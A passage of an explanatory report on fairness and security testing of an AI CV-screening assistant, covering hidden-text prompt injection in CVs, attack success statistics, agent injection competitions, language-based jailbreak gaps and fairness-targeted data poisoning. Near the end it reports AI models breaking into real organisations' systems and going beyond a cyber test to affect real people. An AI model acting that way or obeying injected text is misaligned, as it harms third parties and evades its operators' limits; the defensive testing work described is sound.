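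Calculating these figures also requires knowing who is qualified. If the employer treats its past hiring decisions as correct, and past managers undervalued women, a system that repeats their mistakes will score well on equal opportunity. The employer would do better to have several experts assess a sample of CVs without names, or to check how its hires performed, though the second method leaves out everyone it rejected.

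A statistician can work out the drawbacks of each choice but should not have to decide which are acceptable. The review board should choose the measures and limits after taking legal advice and hearing from job seekers, and a named manager should be accountable for the decision. The board should decide before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could try nine measures and report only the one that the assistant passed.

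### Disputes over what counts as bias

Some researchers use "bias" more broadly than to mean unfairness. Arcuschin and colleagues use it for any systematic change in a decision that a particular detail causes, and leave others to judge whether the change is wrong. A preference for Spanish speakers, for example, would be sensible if the job involved Spanish-speaking customers. The employer therefore has to check whether the job's requirements justify each preference.

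People may also disagree about whether it is fair to favor groups that have suffered discrimination. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black applicants as unfair as one for White applicants. Others might defend the preference for Black applicants as making up for bias elsewhere, but the models in these experiments had no information about what an applicant had faced elsewhere, and no employer had chosen the preference or its size.

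In the United States, the main legal dispute is about practices that treat people equally but produce unequal results. The National Law Review distinguishes two kinds of discrimination under federal employment law. Disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms a protected group more than others. The four-fifths rule developed mainly as a way to detect disparate impact.

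In June 2026 the Justice Department said that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution and had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion, by the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), names the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders objected that Supreme Court decisions over many years had found no conflict with the Constitution. They also opposed the department's view that courts should presume that a selection procedure is job-related.

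*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law rightly judges any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires. If the CV-screening assistant rejected more women because it penalised career breaks, the employer would have to show why an unbroken record mattered for the work.

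The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the law behind them, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that employers will remain liable for disparate impact. Experts consulted for Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advised employers to keep testing. Some employers also have local duties, such as New York City's requirement to audit automated hiring tools for bias.

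## How teams test for security weaknesses

Security testers look for what someone trying to misuse the system could read, change or break, whereas fairness testers assume that applicants submit honest CVs. For an AI system, security testers examine both the ordinary software and the model, then try to combine weaknesses in the two.

### From a map of the system to a combined attack

The testers first follow the data through the CV-screening assistant, from the upload page to the text extractor, the model, the database and the recruiter's email. At each step, they record who can add data, which account the software uses, and what else that account can reach. They might find that the email program can send messages to anyone in the company, or that the database password also opens the payroll system.

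Next they choose the attacker's goals. An applicant may want a higher rank, a thief may want the addresses and work histories in the CVs, and another criminal may only want an employee to click on a link.

Testers can check the ordinary software for old components, missing access checks and files that crash the text extractor. They then test how the model responds to hostile text, and finally try to combine their findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such an operation at Microsoft. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions, which would have looked like a minor finding on its own. They then placed instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them users' private data.

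### An outdated component in a video product

The video-processing product described earlier used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a media program, which left it open to server-side request forgery. This flaw lets an outsider make a company's server send requests for them, and other machines on the network may trust those requests because they come from inside. Microsoft's testers found the flaw by scanning the services the product used, uploading a specially made playlist file and checking the replies for details of internal resources.

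This was a well-known type of flaw, unrelated to the model. Updating FFmpeg removed it, and isolating the program from the network limited what an attacker could do with a future flaw.

The CV-screening assistant's text extractor is in the same position, because it opens files from strangers. The employer should test the extractor with damaged and unusual files, keep it up to date and cut off its access to the rest of the network.

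Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who worked out the content of encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the pieces the service sent them in. The remedy was to change how the service transmitted its replies, because training the model could not have fixed the leak.

### Five kinds of weakness

An attacker can carry out prompt injection directly, by typing instructions to the model, or indirectly, by hiding them in something the model reads. Both can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and other people's text together and often fails to distinguish them.

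Data leakage occurs when a system discloses information to someone who should not have it. Poisoned data is material that an attacker has altered before the model trains on it or retrieves it. Excessive permissions let a system do more than its job requires, which makes every other weakness more dangerous.

| Weakness | How it could affect the assistant | A basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Little risk now, but a chat window for recruiters would create one | Try to make the model ignore its rules in conversation |
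| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in a CV raises the applicant's score | Score the same CV with and without the text |
| Data leakage | One applicant's details appear in another's summary | Put invented details in one CV and search all other output for them |
| Poisoned data | Someone alters the sample CVs that show the model what a good applicant looks like | Check who can edit the samples, then change one in a test copy |
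| Excessive permissions | The assistant can read payroll files | List everything it can reach and remove what it does not need |

OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, includes all of these in its latest list of ten risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes determined about 75% of the ranking and data from 7,714 incidents determined the other 25%.

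Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents of prompt injection. This is only slightly reassuring, because a victim may never notice a successful injection. For example, an employer might interview the wrong applicant because of a hidden sentence and not know there was an incident to report.

### A hidden instruction in a CV

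Suppose an applicant adds a sentence to a CV in white text on a white background, instructing the model to give full marks. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual. The text extractor ignores colour, so it passes the sentence to the model with the rest of the CV.

The model may ignore the hidden sentence or raise the score. It may also repeat a false claim in its summary, or include a link that the employer's own system then emails to the recruiter. If the employer later let the model look up other applicants or send messages itself, a hidden sentence could contain instructions to do those things too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that once a model has credentials or can take actions, an indirect injection can disclose data or make unauthorised changes.

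A useful test measures whether the attack changed the result. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares each CV containing hidden text with the same CV without it. It counts an attack as successful if the model follows the hidden instruction, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the applicant moves into the top category. Testers should also vary what they hide and where. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) combines four kinds of manipulation, including invisible keywords and invented experience, with four positions in the application, giving 16 versions to test.

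Some job applicants already hide text in their CVs. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for hidden text. Manual checks suggest that about 86% of the flags were correct. In the dataset covering the longer period, the share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

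More than 90% of the flagged CVs hid lists of skills, requirements copied from the job advertisement or similar material, rather than instructions to the model. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but some of it dates from 2019 and was probably meant for older software that searched for keywords. By their figures, only about one CV in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction to the model. They did not test whether the hidden text affected an applicant's chances.

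In a controlled experiment reported in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added either a sentence of praise or a direct instruction to one CV. When all ten applicants were equally qualified, the instruction improved the applicant's rank 85% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60% of the time with GPT-4o mini. The praise worked as well as the instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2, but improved the applicant's rank only 7% of the time with GPT-4o mini.

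In another version, five applicants had ten years' experience and five had only five. Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection can "occasionally" put a weaker applicant above a stronger one, but their result for DeepSeek-V3.2 is much worse. The instruction moved weaker applicants up by 6.5 places on average. Five applicants out of ten cannot have an average rank lower than eighth, so most of the weaker applicants must have ended up at or near the top.

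The advantage disappeared when about 80% of applicants used the same trick. But the real rate is near 1%, so the first few people to try it have the most to gain. The experiment used one job, short CVs and two models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the employer would need to repeat the experiment on its own assistant.

### What an attack success rate can show

Even a low attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal, can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

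1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An applicant may be able to upload a CV only once, but could practise on a similar model at home first.

A test with no successes has a similar limit. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so a team that sees no success in 300 attempts can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound. The result applies only to the kind of attack the team tried, so 300 failures with white text don't show whether the system would resist instructions in an image.

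In the study of real CVs, Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both of their detection methods had passed, and found no hidden text. By the same arithmetic, the methods could still have missed hidden text in up to 3% of the passed CVs, or about 1,800, compared with the about 720 cases they correctly found.

Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The measured rate of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards. Presumably some test situations were easy to attack, while in others almost every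 attempt failed. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, a difference that a single rate for the model would have hidden.

Comparing success rates from different tests is even harder. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways to get round a model's own safeguards. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 chances at each request and needed only one success, while the second had a single chance. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a different model, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

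Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also make one system look more vulnerable than another when it isn't. In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge more often marks safe answers as harmful on one system and harmful answers as safe on the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

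Running the same test on two products, as suggested earlier, is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. The attacks must also represent the same threat to both, and someone should check a sample of each product's results for errors by the judge.

### Measurements on AI agents

Most recent research concerns AI agents, which can read messages, edit files or operate websites. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one large test, a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks against 13 models. The attackers controlled part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in its reply to the user.

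Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, they beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The low overall rate would not do much to reassure a company that uses an agent in one of those 13 ways.

The attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but that seems too strong, because more skilled or persistent attackers might do better.

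Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the saved attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks that beat weak models may therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is.

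*AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all now report results on the competition's benchmark, and Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had the best score so far. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem remained despite that improvement. The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which an agent performs a task, such as booking a tutor, and receives data containing the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent then uses an unrelated tool with exactly the values the attacker chose, for example to record a blood pressure reading. Sixteen AI agents, working in eight pairs, searched for text that would work. They shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts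 per scenario.

| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios in which it resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

These results come from attacks run by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in nearly every scenario. A team that used only the weaker attacker would have reported almost no successful injections. An organisation that repeats an old test every year will therefore miss the effect of better attackers, even if its own system has not changed.

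The figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outer defences, and the attackers received a detailed score after every attempt. The actions the attackers tried to trigger were also harmless, so a model that would have refused to do damage could still fail the test. In a smaller experiment with the outer defences on, a similar attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

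Teams also need to report attack success rates alongside a measure of ordinary performance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a defence can lower the attack success rate by refusing many legitimate actions. For example, a screening assistant could reach an attack success rate of zero by rejecting every CV, including those of qualified applicants.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the intrusion took months, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The attackers held fake job interviews, altered a developer tool and took over some of the exchange's own AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the AI tools helped them reach the computers of engineers who worked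 on the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

Sham interviews and altered software are conventional attack methods. But a security expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack.

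Testing those tools only for prompt injection might not have prevented the theft, because the attackers had already taken over engineers' computers. A red team could assume that an attacker controls an employee's computer, then test what the attacker could do with the company's AI tools. Binance also made changes beyond its AI tools, rebuilding systems and revoking the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

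The employer in the example could run a small version of this test by checking whether someone who stole a recruiter's password could use the assistant to collect every CV in the database, and whether anyone would notice.

### Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and can reveal any private information in that input. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, OWASP's 2026 guide similarly says that the surrounding system should contain the damage, since someone will eventually fool the model.

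Several defences still work after an injection has succeeded:

- The model receives one CV at a time, so it has no other applicant's details to reveal.
- Ordinary code accepts only a number and a short summary from the model, and removes any links.
- The email program can write only to named recruiters, whatever the model produces.
- The text extractor runs in isolation, so a malicious file cannot reach other systems.
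- The assistant's accounts cannot open payroll or change its own scoring instructions.

For agents with wider powers, the company can also require a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This works best when such requests are rare, because people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling what the agent does next. For example, the software could fix the sequence of steps before the model opens a document. The document could then affect what a summary says but could not add a step that sends the summary elsewhere.

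None of this stops a hidden sentence from raising a score, because a high score is a permitted output. The employer has to find the sentence or keep it from reaching the model. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs. Two found 7% or less of the CVs with hidden text. The third found 87%, but more than 99% of its warnings were false. The researchers' own methods look for differences between what a person sees and what the software extracts. The cheaper one checks for tiny or background-coloured text, then asks a model whether someone hid it deliberately. It takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV.

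Another approach is to mark the CV clearly as data and tell the model never to follow instructions inside it. Barach tested this on a simulated screener programmed to obey only instructions outside the marked section. Filters alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, while marking the data stopped them all, as the programming guaranteed. Real models are less reliable. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers repeatedly got them to follow instructions in tool results, which the models should also have treated as data. Marking the CV takes almost no effort and probably helps, but the employer should not rely on it alone.

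The red team can test the defences outside the model without finding a working prompt injection. In a test copy of the assistant, the testers replace the model with a simple program that returns whatever an attacker would want, such as a perfect score, a malicious link or a request for another applicant's file. They then check whether and where the system blocks each output.

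## Where fairness and security affect each other

A filter that keeps hidden instructions away from the CV-screening assistant can also block CVs that contain none, and it may block more of them from one group than from another. The security fix would then have caused a fairness problem. A fairness check can also create a security risk, because an employer that starts recording applicants' ethnicity to check for bias creates a sensitive file that attackers may want to steal. These overlaps are the best reason for fairness and security testers to work together.

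### Filters that wrongly flag some groups more often

A filter learns from examples what harmful or fraudulent text looks like. If the examples include little writing from some groups, the filter may treat unfamiliar spelling or phrasing as a warning sign, whatever the text means.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the standard prompts, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that made prompts look just as unusual to a language model did not explain the increases, so the filter was apparently reacting to the dialects themselves. Training it on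 equal amounts of each variety reduced the gap. A model wrote the dialect prompts, so the results might differ for real speakers.

Fraud checks can fail in a similar way. Suppose the employer adds a detector for AI-written cover letters. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which such detectors often wrongly flagged English essays by Chinese students as AI writing, but rarely did so with essays by native speakers. The detector's threshold, which a security engineer might regard as a technical detail, can also determine who gets wrongly accused. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 46.5% of human writing in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at its default threshold. At a threshold that caught 90% of AI text, it flagged none of it.

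Some reported gaps between groups partly reflect the choice of test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a model used to detect hate speech wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. The gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the researchers compared matching sentences. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed, and the tests for most other groups had no equivalent. The matched comparison helps an engineer find the cause, but the unmatched figure may be closer to what people who use those words experience.

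### A filter that blocks 1% of one group and 4% of another

Suppose the employer's filter against hidden instructions blocks 1% of honest CVs from applicants who trained locally and 4% from those who trained abroad. The second group often uses a translation tool that leaves the original text in the file, where a reader cannot see it. The filter mistakes this text for an attack. The assistant advances 20% of the CVs it reads from each group:

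| | Trained locally | Trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest CVs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked by the filter | 10 | 40 |
| Read by the model | 990 | 960 |
| Advance to the recruiter | 198 | 192 |

The impact ratio, which compares the groups' selection rates, is 192 ÷ 198 = 0.97. This easily passes the four-fifths rule, although an honest applicant who trained abroad is four times as likely to be blocked as one in the other group. With 1,000 CVs per group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in blocking rates. With 100 per group, the filter would block about one CV in one group and four in the other, too few to show a real difference. The employer would need roughly 420 honest CVs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large.

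A security team and a fairness team working separately could both miss this problem. If applicants who trained abroad make up a tenth of the total, the filter's overall error rate is 1.3%, which would probably satisfy the security team. The fairness team would find nothing wrong if it compared only the model's scores, because the model never scores blocked CVs.

The filter would also catch few attacks. In the study of real CVs from hireEZ, about one in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction to the model. At that rate, 2,000 applications would include one or two, so the filter would block 50 honest people to stop one or two cheats. A recruiter could read the flagged CVs in about an afternoon, instead of the system rejecting them. Exempting leftover translations from the filter would be riskier, since an attacker could disguise an instruction as one. The fairness team might propose this exemption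 without seeing that risk.

Differences of this size occur in commercial products. Cisco says its guardrail against hostile instructions has a false-positive rate of 2.3% to 5.8%, depending on the language. The company expects a much lower rate in ordinary use because about 14% of its test material was hostile. But the false-positive rate is the share of harmless material that is wrongly flagged, so fewer attacks would not by themselves reduce it.

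### Weaker protection in some languages

Developers often do most of a model's safety training in English, so a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply in another language. This leaves that language's speakers with less protection and gives anyone with a translation tool a way to attack. Microsoft's testers exploited such a weakness by using a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions.

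Microsoft's red team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch after safety training in English only. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks transferred "surprisingly well" to the other three languages, though they give no rates. All four languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from, and the team left open whether the result would hold for languages with less.

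*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an earlier experiment in which attackers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating prompts into languages with little training data. The rate for widely used languages was below 15%.

The average gap now seems much smaller. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. But the gap varied widely between models. In the first three languages, Llama 3.1-8B was less safe by 17.4 points and Mistral Large 3 by 8.8, while several models were slightly safer.

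Some models are more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the same prompts on 61 combinations of model and settings and found this pattern in 22. Many of the 22 were the same model at different settings, so they are not 22 independent findings. Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, whereas GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese.

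In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no gap between the two languages. Aya 101 appeared 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood very little Yoruba. Because a model can appear safe when it does not understand the question, testers need to check that it can answer harmless questions in each language.

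Teams also need to check the AI judge that evaluates the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages by government AI institutes and offices. Safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, while privacy safeguards were worse in English than in the other languages. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, so a team that relied on it could badly misjudge the size of a gap between languages.

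A single figure for all languages can hide weaker safeguards in some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives one rate of harmless responses to harmful requests across seven languages, 94.67% without a system prompt. If the languages had equal weight and six of them scored 96%, the seventh would have scored below 87%. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safeguards can weaken in less common languages and in prompts that mix languages.

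Excessive blocking and weak protection can have the same cause, according to Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. A filter that judges text by its wording will block harmless sentences that resemble abuse and miss abuse in unfamiliar words. They tested five freely available filters in 11 languages. The harmless sentences included some that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. These are some of the results for one filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B:

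| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The filter raised the fewest false alarms for Hindi speakers but missed most of the hate speech written in Hindi, so judging its fairness by false alarms alone would be misleading. Making a filter less sensitive to reduce false alarms for one group can also leave that group less protected. The filter's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so it might do better at its intended job. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells online safety tools.

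Sabadin and colleagues also show that small samples can easily produce a false gap. If a filter wrongly flagged exactly 10% of harmless text in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. A team needs about 200 sentences per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher, and about 800 for a 5-point difference.

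A security team that tests the CV-screening assistant only in English could miss these weaknesses, and so could a fairness team that tests several languages but uses only honest CVs. The two teams could test for them together by hiding the same instruction in CVs in several languages, including languages that no applicant is likely to speak, because an attacker can choose any language.

### Attacks that aim to make a system unfair

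Someone who can alter the data a model learns from can make the model perform badly for one group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) demonstrates this on a widely used census dataset. Corrupted training data reduced the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school.

Ordinary monitoring could easily miss such an attack. If a group makes up 2% of the people a system assesses, a drop of 14.7 points in accuracy for that group lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack designed to preserve overall accuracy, so that people will notice it only if they compare groups. The attacker may not need access to the target model, since *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that corrupted data designed on a substitute model could also work on the real one.

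These experiments used models that the researchers trained themselves, whereas the employer buys a finished language model, so an attacker is more likely to target the assistant's file of sample CVs. A prejudiced employee could replace every strong example from one university with a weak one. The security team might check that the assistant still ranked most applicants sensibly and find nothing wrong. The fairness team might discover lower scores for that university's applicants, assume the cause was ordinary bias and adjust the scoring instructions, leaving the employee free to edit the file again. To catch the attack, someone would have to compare the fairness results with the record of who changed the samples and when.

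### The privacy cost of fairness work

A file that links applicants' names to their ethnicity, disability or religion lets the employer compare results for real groups, but it would do more harm if stolen than the CVs alone. Even a report without names can expose individuals. If only one applicant over 60 reported a disability, a table of results for that group would reveal that person's result.

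Changing a model to make it fairer can increase the risk of a membership inference attack, in which someone studies the model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the model was trained on past job applications, an applicant's current boss could use such an attack to find out that the applicant had been looking for another job.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that fairness constraints could reduce people's privacy. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023) tested more than 160 models in 32 settings, but found that the fairer models resisted existing attacks. It then introduced a more effective attack, which compares the original model's answers with those of the fairer version to help reveal whose records were in the training data. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) found that fairness measures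 also made it easier to infer people's personal attributes.

These results apply to models that make yes-or-no predictions, so they may not carry over to a language model that reads CVs. A sensible precaution is to withdraw the old version when the new one goes into use, so that outsiders cannot query both. A fairness team working alone might keep the old version available for comparison.

More context can also make a filter fairer but reduce privacy. Sabadin and colleagues want filters to judge a message by its role in the conversation, but acknowledge that this exposes more private speech to analysis.

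The employer can reduce the risk by using paired tests with invented names wherever those tests are enough. It should keep real applicants' group data separate from their CVs, give very few people access and set a date for deleting it. The security team should test those protections before anyone collects the data. If the team demanded that the employer collect no group data, nobody could measure how the assistant treats real groups.

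### One team or two

A joint team is more likely to notice these problems because its members see both the attack results and the comparisons between groups. It can also save work, because both kinds of test need a safe copy of the assistant, invented CVs and many repeated runs.

Fairness review and security testing require different skills and kinds of evidence, and few people are good at both. The findings also need different handling. An employer may have to keep a security flaw secret until someone fixes it, but may need to discuss a fairness problem openly with the people affected before deciding what a fair result would be.

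The greatest danger of a joint team is probably that urgent security work will crowd out fairness work. If an intruder is copying CVs today, the team will drop everything else. A 3-point gap between groups in a CV filter's error rates rarely seems urgent, so it can go unfixed for months while people continue to lose interviews.

Microsoft's red team has increasingly tested for harms other than security failures since 2021, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues count violent content, self-harm and child abuse material among those harms, so fairness itself may not have received much more time. The team also leaves standard safety benchmarks to other teams at Microsoft, so even this joint team does not do all of the testing itself.

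Direct comparisons of joint and separate teams seem to be lacking. Separate teams with a few compulsory joint checks are probably better for an organisation large enough to staff both. Before the security team switches on a filter, a statistician should compare how many legitimate CVs it blocks in each group. A security engineer should try to steal data from a test copy of the system before the fairness team collects any sensitive data. A small employer will have to give both jobs to the same people. It should reserve days for fairness testing, and only the manager who can stop the launch should be able to reassign those days.

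## Hiring or requiring third-party testers

A third-party tester comes from outside both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. An organisation might hire one because its own staff lack a skill, or because outsiders would not trust its staff to judge their own product. Some laws also require third-party testing. The terms of the contract can matter as much as the tester's ability, because the tester can examine only what the contract allows and the client often keeps some control over what the tester publishes.

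### What to settle before testing starts

The scope sets out what the testers will and will not examine. A firm hired to test "the model" in the CV-screening assistant might spend a week questioning the developer's model without uploading a CV. The employer should specify that the test covers the whole route from the upload page to the recruiter's email, and list the failures to look for, including unequal scores.

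Outside testers need rules of engagement, just as internal ones do. The organization hiring them may also need written permission from the model's developer and the company that hosts the software, because either could forbid attacks on its service. Without permission, the testers could lose their accounts partway through the test or break the law.

The employer must also decide whether to allow tests on the live system. A test copy protects real applicants only if it is properly isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

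The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. The contract for testing the assistant should require testers to confirm for themselves that the test environment is isolated before the first attack, for example by trying to reach an outside website. It should also specify who can stop the test and whom to call if anything escapes that environment.

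Testers may hold private CVs and a list of unfixed flaws, which makes them attractive targets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and ran up substantial usage. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The employer can reduce the risk by supplying invented CVs and setting a deadline for the testers to delete everything else.

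The contract should include a retest, because the employer will probably change the system in response to the first report. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, one from February 2026 and one from March. It published both reviews, explained how they differed, and promised an update if changes to the public version of the report affected its opinion. An employer could ask for an updated review after each repair and each model update. Otherwise, it might show customers a favourable report on a version it has since replaced.

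### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

A tester who can only use a system learns different things from one who can read its records or look inside the model:

| Access | What it can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only: send inputs and read outputs | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs in the tests | The cause, and whether real users have already suffered from it |
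| Logs and documents | Whether the organisation's evidence supports its claims, and whether a known failure has occurred in use | Anything the organisation did not record or hand over |
| Model internals: the model's stored numbers and its activity as it works | Evidence about what causes an answer | Faults in the surrounding software, and what recruiters do with the result |
| Staff and internal tools | Whether people work as the documents describe | Problems that the available staff do not know about or will not discuss |

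With interface access, a tester could upload pairs of CVs to the assistant and show that hidden text raises scores. With the logs, the same tester could search for applicants who had already used the trick. Neither kind of access would show how the model reached a score. Karvonen and Marks needed access to models' internals to suppress their representation of race. The employer cannot offer that access because it only buys use of the model, so a tester would have to ask the developer.

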